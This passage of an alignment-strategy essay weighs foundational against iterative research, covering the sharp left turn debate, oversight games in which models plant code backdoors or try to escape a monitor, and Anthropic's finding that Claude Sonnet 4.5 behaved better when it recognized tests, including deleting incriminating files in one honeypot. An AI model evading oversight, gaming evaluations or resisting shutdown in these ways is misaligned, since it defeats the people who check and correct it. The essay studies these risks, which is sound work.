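With p = 0.1, this falls to one half after about 6.6 periods, and with p = 0.05, after about 13.5. Halving the risk therefore roughly doubles the time available for finding something better, including a solution to the shared problem.

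The formula assumes that p stays the same and that surviving one period doesn't change the chance of surviving the next. Someone who expects a sharp left turn would reject both assumptions. They think p might stay close to zero for years and then jump close to one, and that improvements made before the jump would do little to reduce the risk after it.

### The exchange over marginal progress

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticized the incremental approach in the comments under Google DeepMind's December 2025 post on its change of priority. He thought a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist". His examples included tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, alarming demonstrations and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He wrote that whole areas of the field were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing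 that could solve misalignment". He thought much of their work aimed to produce a persuasive memo for politicians.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that many people do believe such approaches can reduce the risk substantially, and that nearly all progress is marginal. His examples included AI control, which means precautions that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Either might prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that the problem was solved. Another commenter did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought marginal work could still greatly reduce the risk. This commenter added that a complete change of approach might achieve more or might waste a great deal of time.

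Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it for two different complaints. He objected to work whose benefits are mainly political, and he wanted the work that does try to align models to involve less engineering and more science. He used "science" to mean research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognize in advance. He classed Shah's examples as engineering. Shah accepted the label for the sake of argument, but noted that it covered much of what most people call science and repeated that most progress comes from such work.

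By the end they were closer than they had first appeared. Ngo put the probability of catastrophe below 50% and agreed that engineering might reduce it. But he thought this would require luck, and that engineering could also do harm. Within AI safety, he considered only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability robustly good. Shah also thought engineering could backfire, but expected it to reduce the risk substantially overall.

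Shah also found Ngo's position odd because of how success usually depends on effort in complicated situations. He pictures an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. One such curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where P is the chance of success and x measures how favourable the situation is. Suppose some piece of engineering raises x by 0.2. If P was 50%, it rises to about 55%. If P was 5%, it rises only to about 6%. Someone who thinks the chance of success is middling should therefore expect many modest improvements to help.

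Shah named some exceptions, such as when a person is 70% sure that things will almost certainly go well and 30% sure that they will almost certainly go badly. If "almost certainly" means 99%, the overall chance of success is about 70%, but the same improvement adds only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about four on a single curve at 70%.

The q·s model with u = 0.7 and q = 0.05 roughly represents the view of someone who believes in a shared failure point. In this model, scheme B is very unlikely to succeed if the objection is sound. If the objection is unsound, scheme B works half the time, which is the steepest part of the curve. So engineering keeps most of its value in the 30% of cases where the objection is wrong. To dismiss engineering, a person would have to be nearly certain that the objection is sound, or think that alignment will be easy whenever the objection is wrong.

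Ngo's concern about harm is harder to answer. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) recalls that researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards methods for overseeing much stronger AI, and says that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". Meanwhile, RLHF helped turn language models into popular products. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed, and billions of dollars flowed into AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, believes that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds this implausible given the raters' preference. One commenter on his retrospective suggests that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, in which case safety researchers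 may not have had a much better option.

In the model, whether this harm outweighs the benefit can depend on a person's credence in the universal objection. Suppose a line of research raises s from 0.5 to 0.6 but also brings advanced AI forward, so that q falls from 0.05 to 0.04. For someone certain of the objection, the chance of success falls from 0.025 to 0.024. For someone with a credence of 0.7, it rises from about 0.168 to 0.197. These numbers are invented, but they show how careful people could disagree about whether the same research is harmful or clearly worthwhile.

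### Comparing oversight in four games

Engels and colleagues provide one of the clearest examples of what researchers can learn by comparing schemes in practice. They built four games in which a weaker AI, the Guard, tries to oversee a stronger one, the Houdini. In each game, they tested many pairs of language models and rated every model's skill in each role.

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with probability

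1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent should win one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general capability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap there means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

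One study tested the prediction that skill at any game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises steadily, then levels off once the model plays perfectly. It used a simple counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted pattern.

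The four oversight games were more complicated:

- In Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the mafia and eliminates a villager each night. The five villagers, who are the Guards, discuss their suspicions each day and vote to remove someone.
- In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question for three rounds. The Guard is the judge.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a program so that it gives a wrong output on one chosen input. The program must still pass its original tests, and the Guard must fail to notice the change.
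- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out. (Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play.)

| Game | Houdini's skill as general capability rises | Guard's skill as general capability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises | rises faster | 13.5% |
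| Debate | flat | rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises steeply | rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | mostly flat | rises | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings and calculated the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success.

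An invented example shows why extra steps can help. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. A Houdini that is 400 points more capable than its Guard cancels the advantage, so direct oversight works half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With two intermediates, the overall success rate falls to about 56% because more steps can go wrong. If Guards start with no advantage, direct oversight works only about 9% of the time, and adding one intermediate model reduces this to about 6%.

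The comparison suggests that developers should prefer arrangements that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the evader. It also shows that stronger Houdinis won more often at Backdoor Code because they were more likely to write a working backdoor, not because they were better at hiding one.

Debate's lead in the table is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. More capable judges did better on only three of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues used, and performance on the fourth was mostly flat.

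The study gives those who believe in a shared failure point some evidence of a common difficulty, since oversight generally became less successful as the gap grew in four quite different games. Success fell at different rates across the games, so some arrangements may tolerate a larger gap than others. In terms of the q·s model, schemes may differ in how complete a solution they need.

But the study can't test the step that worries Soares most. Nested oversight assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once a weaker model has overseen it successfully. Catching a model in a game of Mafia doesn't make it honest, and a model with hidden aims might oversee others well until it had to oversee a stronger model with similar aims. Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to be deceptive, so they didn't study deception that arises in training. They also treat the steps as independent, though they acknowledge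 that in practice errors could compound from one step to the next. Finally, their estimates extend straight lines beyond the models they tested, and a sharp left turn would be a sudden break in those lines.

Ngo expects scalable oversight research to produce useful training data for current models but not to work reliably on much more capable ones. The low success rates at a 400-point gap fit this expectation, though they come from simple games and from models that are now old.

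### Spreading bets over easy and hard scenarios

A developer that doesn't know how hard alignment is can spread its research over several possibilities. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* set out such a plan, covering three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques such as RLHF are nearly sufficient. In intermediate ones, preventing a catastrophe takes a major scientific effort, which can succeed. In pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and people should not build it.

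Anthropic proposed to develop both alignment techniques and ways of measuring how safe a model is. If alignment is easy, the measurements would confirm that the techniques worked. If it is moderately hard, both would be essential. In the hardest case, the techniques would fail, and the measurements would help Anthropic convince others of the danger in time for them to stop. This last use is close to the persuasive memo that Ngo complained about, but persuasion may be the most valuable product of safety research if the problem has no solution.

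Combining safeguards can be well worth doing even if they could all fail together, but the benefit depends on how much of the risk they share. Suppose each safeguard fails 30% of the time. In 10% of all cases it fails because of a problem that every safeguard shares, and its other failures are independent of theirs. Adding a second safeguard reduces the chance of total failure from 30% to about 14%, and a third reduces it to about 11%, but no number of safeguards can bring it below 10%. If the shared problem instead accounts for 29 of the 30 percentage points, adding safeguards can reduce the chance of total failure by at most one percentage point.

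Dung and Mai found that the failure modes of different techniques overlap. This suggests that the shared portion is not small, though they did not measure its size.

Anthropic's plan has a further answer to the objection, because stopping in time doesn't require any alignment technique to work. But somebody has to notice that the techniques have failed, and *Core Views* recognized that this could be difficult. If a model passed even very demanding tests, alignment might be easy, or the model might be deceiving its testers and the situation might be as bad as possible. Anthropic thought interpretability offered the best chance of distinguishing the two, and described reverse-engineering neural networks as a big and risky bet.

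Lindsey announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from full reverse-engineering towards work that would be useful sooner. According to Ngo, the company has also pushed hard to automate alignment research. Both changes could help a great deal in an intermediate scenario, but they offer less protection in the hardest scenario, where the company would most need an independent way to tell a safe model from a deceptive one.

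Nearly all the research in Anthropic's plan also depends on experiments with existing models, so a wrong conclusion from those experiments could affect several bets at once. The field can diversify more than one company can. Other funders can pay for agent foundations, whose results don't depend on current models behaving honestly in tests. That adds a bet that may fail for different reasons, even if those funders expect most useful progress to come from iteration.

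## Do alignment schemes really share one failure point?

The argument for shifting research effort starts from the claim that all the alignment schemes under consideration fail at the same point. The fullest attempt to show this is Soares's July 2022 survey, in which he asks what each of about fifteen approaches would do about the sharp left turn.

### Why capabilities might outrun alignment

A month earlier, Soares had described the turn in more detail in *A central AI alignment problem*. In his scenario, a team at some point trains an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, and it masters subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world almost on its own. At the same time, its good behaviour turns out to have been shallow. Like Wentworth, Soares draws on human evolution. People could land on the Moon without natural selection having favoured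 skill at rocket engineering, but the intelligence that got them there didn't make them care about spreading their genes.

Soares expects an AI's competence to generalise further than its alignment because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. The same logic underlies these tasks, as arithmetic underlies every sum about bags of apples. Systems therefore tend to develop general competence from many starting points. But competence can serve almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls an AI's goal towards the one its developers intended. Steven Byrnes's long review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), explains the difference in terms of feedback. An AI can learn from experiments and failed plans that its beliefs are wrong, but the world gives it no such feedback when its goals are wrong.

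Competence also works against some of the restraints that developers add. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. After the turn, its training to accept shutdown fails because an AI that is no longer running can't pursue its goal, while its training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs help with any goal. The AI doesn't have to redesign itself for this to happen, just as humans outstripped chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own brains.

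### Four plans under the test

Soares tests most of the plans through imagined dialogues, and most of the researchers portrayed in them didn't see the text before it appeared.

In Soares's view, truthful AI assumes the hard problem is already solved, because developers would first have to keep the AI truthful through the turn. The idea would help only if truthfulness were more likely than other goals to survive, and it looks like an especially difficult goal. It is harder to specify than diamond, which is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular pattern, because it depends on what the operators will understand, what an AI can honestly leave out, and which translations of its strange concepts would manipulate the operators.

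Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, replied that the paper did not try to solve the hard part. Cotton-Barratt hoped that an institution built around truthfulness would leave society better able to handle problems like alignment, and that the subject would attract talented people who weren't yet working on them. So *Truthful AI*, one of the four plans, was not really an alignment scheme.

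Soares objects that the trained reporter plan assumes an AI gains most of its abilities through gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps during training. Humans acquired most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks, not from their genes. If an AI also learns a great deal outside training, developers may have no quick way to train out the bad behaviour that a reporter finds. Soares compares a reporter that falls behind the AI's concepts to a project that scans animals' brains throughout evolution. The scientists become quite good at telling what a mammal is seeing, but their tools can't interpret a human thinking about topology.

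As the survey describes it, Drexler's idea is to avoid the hard problem by using narrow AI services to make the world safe before anyone builds a dangerous general system. Soares expects the general systems to come first. One commenter thought the survey misrepresented the idea, and defended dividing a system into modules because people can inspect what passes between them, which makes it much easier to catch modules that are plotting together.

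Soares views interpretability more favorably and wants more of it, but thinks it would be enough only if the tools survived the turn, researchers understood the AI deeply, and the AI's design made it unusually easy to aim at a chosen concept. Soares doubts that researchers will achieve any of the three, and also complains that most interpretability researchers seemed to have set themselves much easier targets.

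In a footnote, Soares counts about three approaches that address part of the problem, all supported by his own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wentworth's work on natural abstractions might help if it succeeded far beyond Soares's expectations, and so might very ambitious interpretability. Two more could make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the central problem. At least nine either assume the problem away or are meant to avoid it.

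Soares was pleasantly surprised by how many approaches were relevant, but pessimistic because so few people worked on them. Only three to six people were doing the kind of research MIRI supported, and Soares expected it to take a century at the previous decade's pace. Soares therefore predicted "death by problem not assailed". With fifty people, one of them might find an insight that leads to a full solution. Soares would have been more hopeful about two hundred people making a hundred fairly independent attempts, even while expecting any particular attempt to fail.

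The count of nine or more plans is better evidence that the obstacle is neglected than that every plan fails because of it. The favoured research programmes still face the objection, since working on an obstacle is not the same as overcoming it. But while some of the nine or more plans need a solution to the obstacle, others might work without one. If any of those did, the objection would not apply to every scheme.

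### Replies from the researchers in the dialogues

Paul Christiano, who helped pose the ELK problem, replied in the comments that the objection was too vague to use. The warning that a reporter might lose track of an AI's concepts seemed to him to restate either that ELK might fail or that an AI might learn outside training. The Alignment Research Center tried to describe specific ways an AI's abilities could extend beyond its training. The AI might have an accurate causal model of the world, follow longer chains of valid deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. The Center then checked whether a proposed solution would keep up in each case. Christiano had found real problems this way, but none that ruled out the approach.

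Christiano also denied that the sharp left turn summed up a pattern of past failures. Existing strategies fail in more basic ways that researchers can already describe, such as when people can't judge a debate because the debaters can exploit them. Nobody had a strategy that passed all the concrete tests and then failed only at the turn.

John Wentworth replied that finding an accurate concrete version of a problem may be the hardest part of solving it. If so, researchers who work only on the parts they can already describe will make little progress on the rest. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer to ignore a known kind of attack because the real danger is attacks nobody has imagined. A deep problem should show up in particular cases, and studying those cases is a good way to learn about it.

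Wentworth's point is a reason not to dismiss an obstacle just because nobody can describe it well yet, but it is a weaker reason to move many researchers onto it. Until someone can say what would count as progress, a funder can't tell work on the obstacle from work on something else.

Soares also imagines a conversation with someone who shares the technical intuitions of Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah. This person calls Soares "characteristically overconfident" about the turn and thinks a clever idea may yet make the problem easy. Shah himself considered Soares overconfident and thought the turn unlikely enough to concentrate on other dangers, but he agreed that his preferred methods would probably not help much if the turn happened as Soares described it. Ngo shared the worry but was less confident, and suggested a credence of perhaps 20% in Soares's view. That is far below the 83% at which foundational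 work overtook scheme comparison in the worked model.

So Shah and Soares disagreed more about whether the turn will happen than about what it would do to existing schemes. Even a thorough survey of schemes can't settle whether it will happen.

### Four candidates for the central obstacle

Others who believe in a central obstacle don't all name the same one. Wentworth's candidate is abstraction. Stuart Armstrong's is value extrapolation, the problem of extending judgements about what is desirable from familiar examples to new situations. People can give many examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, but a definition that separates those examples perfectly can fail in new situations.

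Armstrong's team built a small test of this with pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, the expression on the face always matches a word written across it, so an algorithm can't determine which of the two the label refers to. It then receives unlabelled pictures where they disagree, such as a smiling face with the word "sad". A good algorithm should identify both possible meanings of the label and keep them as candidates. Armstrong thinks alignment requires this kind of ability.

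Rob Bensinger, who helped write and edit Soares's essays, agreed that somebody must eventually solve value extrapolation but said interpretability was the big bottleneck. Bensinger also doubted that cautious image classifiers would help much with more general AI, and compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator.

These candidates have a good deal in common, since they all concern the difficulty of keeping an AI aimed at something people specified in older concepts as its own concepts change with learning. Soares thinks the first step in directing an AI is being able to identify its concepts through such a change. Wentworth says his own work resembles a much more ambitious version of interpretability. Armstrong wants every increase in an AI's capabilities to update what it is trying to do, which Soares takes to mean that alignment should generalize when capabilities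 do.

We can test whether they are the same problem by imagining a complete solution to each and asking what developers would still lack.

| Problem solved | What developers would still lack |
|---|---|
| Keeping an AI directed at a chosen goal (Soares) | A good goal, since the AI might reliably make nothing but diamonds |
| Abstraction (Wentworth) | A way to make the AI pursue the concept they had identified |
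| Value extrapolation (Armstrong) | A way to make the AI act on the right values as well as know them |
| Interpretability (Bensinger) | A way to change a bad goal once they had found it |

By this test they are four connected problems. A single theory might still solve several of them, and the best evidence would be a proof that any solution to one gives a solution to another. An easier test would be to ask people from each camp, separately, to mark the earliest step that fails in each of the same ten schemes. If their answers agreed, the different names would matter much less. Soares's survey includes only one person's answers.

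Even Soares's candidate may not be a single problem. Soares treats building an AI that reliably makes diamonds as easier than building one that does good. One commenter pointed out that the method for keeping an AI directed at its intended goal might depend on what that goal is. Progress on getting an AI to pursue human values could then be useless for getting one to make diamonds.

The more obstacles there are, the less foundational work on any one of them can achieve. Suppose developers need solutions to all four problems, and each has an independent 50% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Guaranteeing a solution to one would raise this only to 12.5%, because the other three could still block every scheme.

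### Can anyone name the failing step in each scheme?

Three checks help distinguish a shared failure point from a general doubt. The most basic check is whether a critic can find the same failing step in each scheme.

Truthful AI works only if the AI's trained commitment to the truth lasts through the turn. The same applies to the goals that RLHF produces. A trained reporter has to stay honest and also keep understanding the AI's concepts. Interpretability tools have no goals to preserve, so they only need to keep working.

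An AI's thinking could become unreadable while its goal stayed the same, or its goal could change in a way that people could easily see. Because these two steps are separate, a method that keeps goals stable wouldn't necessarily help researchers read new concepts.

AI services are a third case. If every service stays narrow, no general goal has to survive, and the scheme fails only if narrow services are too weak or too slow. Soares may be right that they are, but fixing that would require better services or more time. The sharp left turn therefore passes this check for schemes that depend on a trained goal and, in a different form, for schemes that depend on reading an AI's concepts, but it fails for services.

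### Would the same objection rule out things that work?

Every useful machine-learning system has to work in situations outside its training. A translation program, for example, has to translate new sentences. If "it must generalize" were the whole objection, it would rule out translation as well as alignment. Soares's sharp left turn argument avoids this problem by giving a reason why abilities should generalize better than goals. *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem than people usually think*, a later defence, argues that readers often miss this mechanism and think the claim is only that capabilities have generalized further than alignment.

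Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the main evidence for the mechanism is misleading. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a human brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than evolution allowed. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning for every one they keep, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden progress in AI.

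Pope also points to what has happened in AI so far. He lists eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven capability advances, such as better rules for choosing model size and more efficient training. He expects no catastrophic failure in any of the 88 combinations, though some would need ordinary engineering. Anyone can test this by choosing a pair at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, including mechanistic interpretability.

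Soares could accept success in all 88 cases, because the objection concerns a much larger change. The objection passes this check, but only because it applies to a situation in which no alignment method has a track record. The essay on the turn says in advance that a language model's skill at answering moral questions would be little evidence that alignment is easy.

The human case is then the closest thing to a test, and people interpret it in opposite ways. Modern humans are badly misaligned if the measure is how well they spread their genes. As Byrnes notes, hardly anyone bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. But another commenter on Soares's survey compared people's behaviour now with their behaviour in the environment where they evolved, and they still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food as they did then. This may be the better comparison for AI, since developers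 choose the training data as well as the measure of success. If so, humans are an example of goals that lasted fairly well through an enormous growth in ability.

### Does the objection hold when stated precisely?

The sharp left turn combines four claims: that an AI's abilities extend to many new subjects, that they do so at roughly the same time, that the alignment methods that worked before stop working, and that people can't repair the damage in time. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 24%. Someone who thinks a gradual change would be just as dangerous can drop the claim about timing, which raises the figure to about 34%.

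Another disagreement is about where an AI's abilities come from. In one of the dialogues, an imagined Vivek Hebbar argues that every step of training teaches an AI a little about how to get things done and a little about what to aim for, so if developers could score outcomes perfectly, enough training should make it both capable and aligned. Soares answers that much of the AI's ability will come from learning outside training, where developers' scores have no influence.

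Byrnes describes the turn more exactly. It begins when AI can learn on its own without limit, which requires it to produce ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models couldn't yet learn this way to any significant degree. AI can already improve in formal mathematics with the help of programs that check proofs, but Byrnes is more concerned with subjects such as philosophy, law and business, where no program can check whether an idea is good and the learner has to rely on judgement.

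An AI that learns this way will keep creating situations its training never included. To show what might happen, Byrnes invents Ev, a minor goddess who designs humans to spread their genes in Africa 100,000 years ago. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests them there. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed.

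Ev would certainly be surprised, but Byrnes leaves open whether she would be disappointed. This version of the objection is clearer than the original, but its conclusion is weaker. If it is right, developers will struggle to foresee what a powerful AI comes to want, which is alarming but doesn't mean that every alignment method must fail. Byrnes leans towards pessimism overall, but thinks an AI that solves technical problems for people might or might not stay helpful as it learned. To judge which is more likely, Byrnes would want to know how the AI acquired its new abilities.

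Beren Millidge and Pope argue the opposite, that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. People can have firm preferences about things nobody knows how to do. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still object to one, so an AI that learned people's preferences could apply them to plans far beyond its present abilities. Byrnes accepts that such a motive could guide an AI in a wide range of situations if it were robust. They disagree about whether it would stay robust while the AI repeatedly revised its own ideas.

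Byrnes's version of the objection is therefore more specific than "it must generalize". It concerns a particular kind of learning, and it also indicates when a scheme might escape. If people took part in every round of that learning and corrected the AI's aims each time, the gap would be unlikely to open. Byrnes doubts that developers will keep people so closely involved once their AI can manage without them.

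### If the objection holds for most schemes but not all

Some proposals may be exceptions, including close human involvement of this kind and a set of narrow services. A commenter on Soares's survey described an agent design that the survey did not cover, with a proof that a suitable setting stops it from trying to kill everyone while it eventually matches human intelligence. The proof makes a strong assumption about what the agent can learn, and the design is far too demanding to run as it stands. Byrnes raises the possibility of giving AI social and moral drives like those of humans and accepting whatever it comes to value. People already do something similar when they leave the future to the next generation.

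Even if some schemes avoid the obstacle, its neglect would still be a good reason to study it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that developers will choose a scheme that needs the shared problem solved. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 with scheme B would then gain 0.0225, compared with 0.025 in the earlier example. In this case, foundational work loses only a tenth of its value when the objection is common rather than universal.

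The exceptions weaken the case against comparing schemes much more. If one of them had a 30% chance of working, persuading developers to use it instead of scheme B would raise the chance of success by 0.275, about twelve times the 0.0225 gain from foundational work. It would then be most useful to compare how much each scheme depends on a goal that must survive unsupervised learning. Comparing performance on today's tasks could favor the wrong scheme, because narrow services and constant human involvement both give up some speed and generality. A developer that adopts either approach may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

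## Can experiments on present models reveal the failure in advance?

If alignment schemes share a failure point and it causes visible trouble in models too weak to do lasting harm, researchers can study the trouble, try repairs and check them on the next model. If the failure point stays hidden, or appears only beyond some level of capability, as in Soares's sharp left turn, experiments will look reassuring until it is too late to use their results. Much of the disagreement between supporters of iterative research and supporters of foundational work is about which case to expect.

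### The problems that iteration leaves behind

John Wentworth made the best-known argument against relying on iteration in a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this loop works for AI alignment, so most of the danger lies in worlds where it fails. He concludes that people who want to reduce the danger should mostly work on those cases.

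Two ways the loop could fail were already familiar. An AI's capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first system to make the jump has to be right on the first try, or a model might behave well to deceive its developers, who would then learn nothing from watching it. Wentworth thinks other failures are more robust.

One of these is training that hides problems, which can happen even when the AI is weak. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and the customers are no better off. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes because he thinks it similarly fixes some problems but makes the remaining ones harder to see.

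Iteration also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works perfectly, and he publishes it without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. An AI adviser could raise the question, but people would have to be able to judge its advice. A medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder might hear from one adviser that the powder will explode and from another that the process is a ritual for seeing distant places. He would know too little chemistry to tell which adviser was right, even if the two debated.

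Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no engine test would have shown what decades of exposure to lead did to people. Finally, trial and error needs a measurable result. In an example Wentworth borrows from Paul Christiano, a campaigner can learn by experiment what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants.

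Large organizations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity is still here. Wentworth answers this objection by arguing that humanity survived only because it was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology.

The weak step in the argument is inferring where effort should go from where the danger lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that iteration has a 60% chance of working, and that people succeed 90% of the time if it works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. About 86% of the total risk then comes from cases where iteration fails. But a project that raises the chance of success from 90% to 95% where iteration works adds 3 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while one that raises it from 5% to 6% where iteration fails adds only 0.4. To match the first project, work on the harder case would have to raise success there from 5% to 12.5%. Wentworth avoids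 this problem by assuming that people will fix visible problems anyway, which leaves little for extra effort to improve where iteration works.

The division into two sorts of world is also too sharp. In any world, iteration will probably work for some problems and not others, and research can move a problem from one group to the other. For example, a tool that reveals a model's reasoning lets researchers iterate on something they previously couldn't see. Developers may have only one attempt at getting the first very powerful system right, but they can still learn a great deal from weaker systems if those fail in related ways.

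### What each view predicts

Soares recalls people who promised to change their minds if language models turned out to be mysteriously worse at ethical questions than at others. He replied that his view did not predict "all that much more advance evidence" than people already had in 2022.

This makes the view hard to test, because an observation is evidence only if one view makes it more likely than the other does. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in the universal objection, and thinks present models had a 90% chance of behaving well if the objection is sound and a 95% chance if it is not. Seeing good behaviour should lower their credence only to about 0.69. If they had thought good behaviour only 50% likely under the objection, their credence should fall to about 0.55. Soares's statement amounts to claiming that the two likelihoods are close. In that case, he can't count much of the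 bad behaviour of present models in his favour either.

Wentworth's argument is easier to test because at least one of its mechanisms should already operate in weak systems. If training hides problems, a model trained against a known failure should improve on tests for that failure but hardly improve on independent tests. Equal improvement on both would count against his argument.

People who rely on iteration also make predictions that could turn out false. They need test results to be a fair guide to behaviour outside the tests, and repairs to work in situations the training did not cover. They also need serious failures to show up in tests first, or at least to show up in the world while the damage is still small. Anthropic has published evidence on each of these points.

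### A perfect score on a test the model recognized

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, turned out to have done well on tests partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives a more complicated account than the one Google DeepMind's team later repeated.

The main test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been giving away its secrets. Emails reveal that a compliance check is coming, and a maintenance window offers a chance to delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

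The researchers then suppressed various patterns in the model's activations that seemed to represent this recognition. Suppressing each one made the remarks less common. With most of them, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the widely quoted figure of about 8% comes from the strongest effects. When the researchers suppressed ten random patterns with the same force, the model still took no misaligned actions, so the disturbance alone did not explain the result. Even at its worst, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly less often than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time with nothing suppressed.

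The effect also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Suppression made it misbehave in one or a few of the 50. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. On a test about financial crimes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

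Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour was "partially conditioned" on evaluation awareness. This doesn't show that the model behaved well to pass the test, because recognizing a test might have reminded it of its ethical principles.

Supporters of iteration can point out that Anthropic and two outside organizations noticed the problem before release. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being tested, without prompting, in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. When asked directly to distinguish tests from real use, the model did no better than earlier models, so it may mainly have become more likely to mention tests it already could detect. Researchers then used interpretability tools to estimate roughly how much the awareness mattered, and much of the improvement over the previous model seemed to be real.

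People who distrust iteration can reply that a standard safety test became much less informative within one generation of models, and that researchers noticed largely because the model wrote down its suspicions. It did not always do so. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the model's normal answer did not mention a test, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed a pattern linked to evaluation awareness. Anthropic suggests that unspoken awareness may have contributed to the normal answer, though suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception but could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained this result.

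The LessWrong discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* includes a short version of the dispute. One participant argued that in some parts of the evaluation the model could not tell a test from real use, so its good behaviour there could not be due to awareness of being tested. Another replied that this was not strong evidence, because a scheming model's best strategy is usually to misbehave very rarely, when it is very confident.

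The statistics support the second participant. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests, and one that misbehaved once in a million opportunities would almost certainly pass. But good behaviour doesn't support a hypothesis that predicts good behaviour in nearly every test. Evidence for that hypothesis would have to come from examining the model's internals or from observing one of the rare occasions when it misbehaved.

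### Repairing the behaviour or only the score

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented honeypots similar to those in the test, which is another reason for the near-perfect score. This training may also have helped the model recognize the test. When Anthropic released the model, it suspected that its awareness of being tested came from training on behaviours like those being tested.

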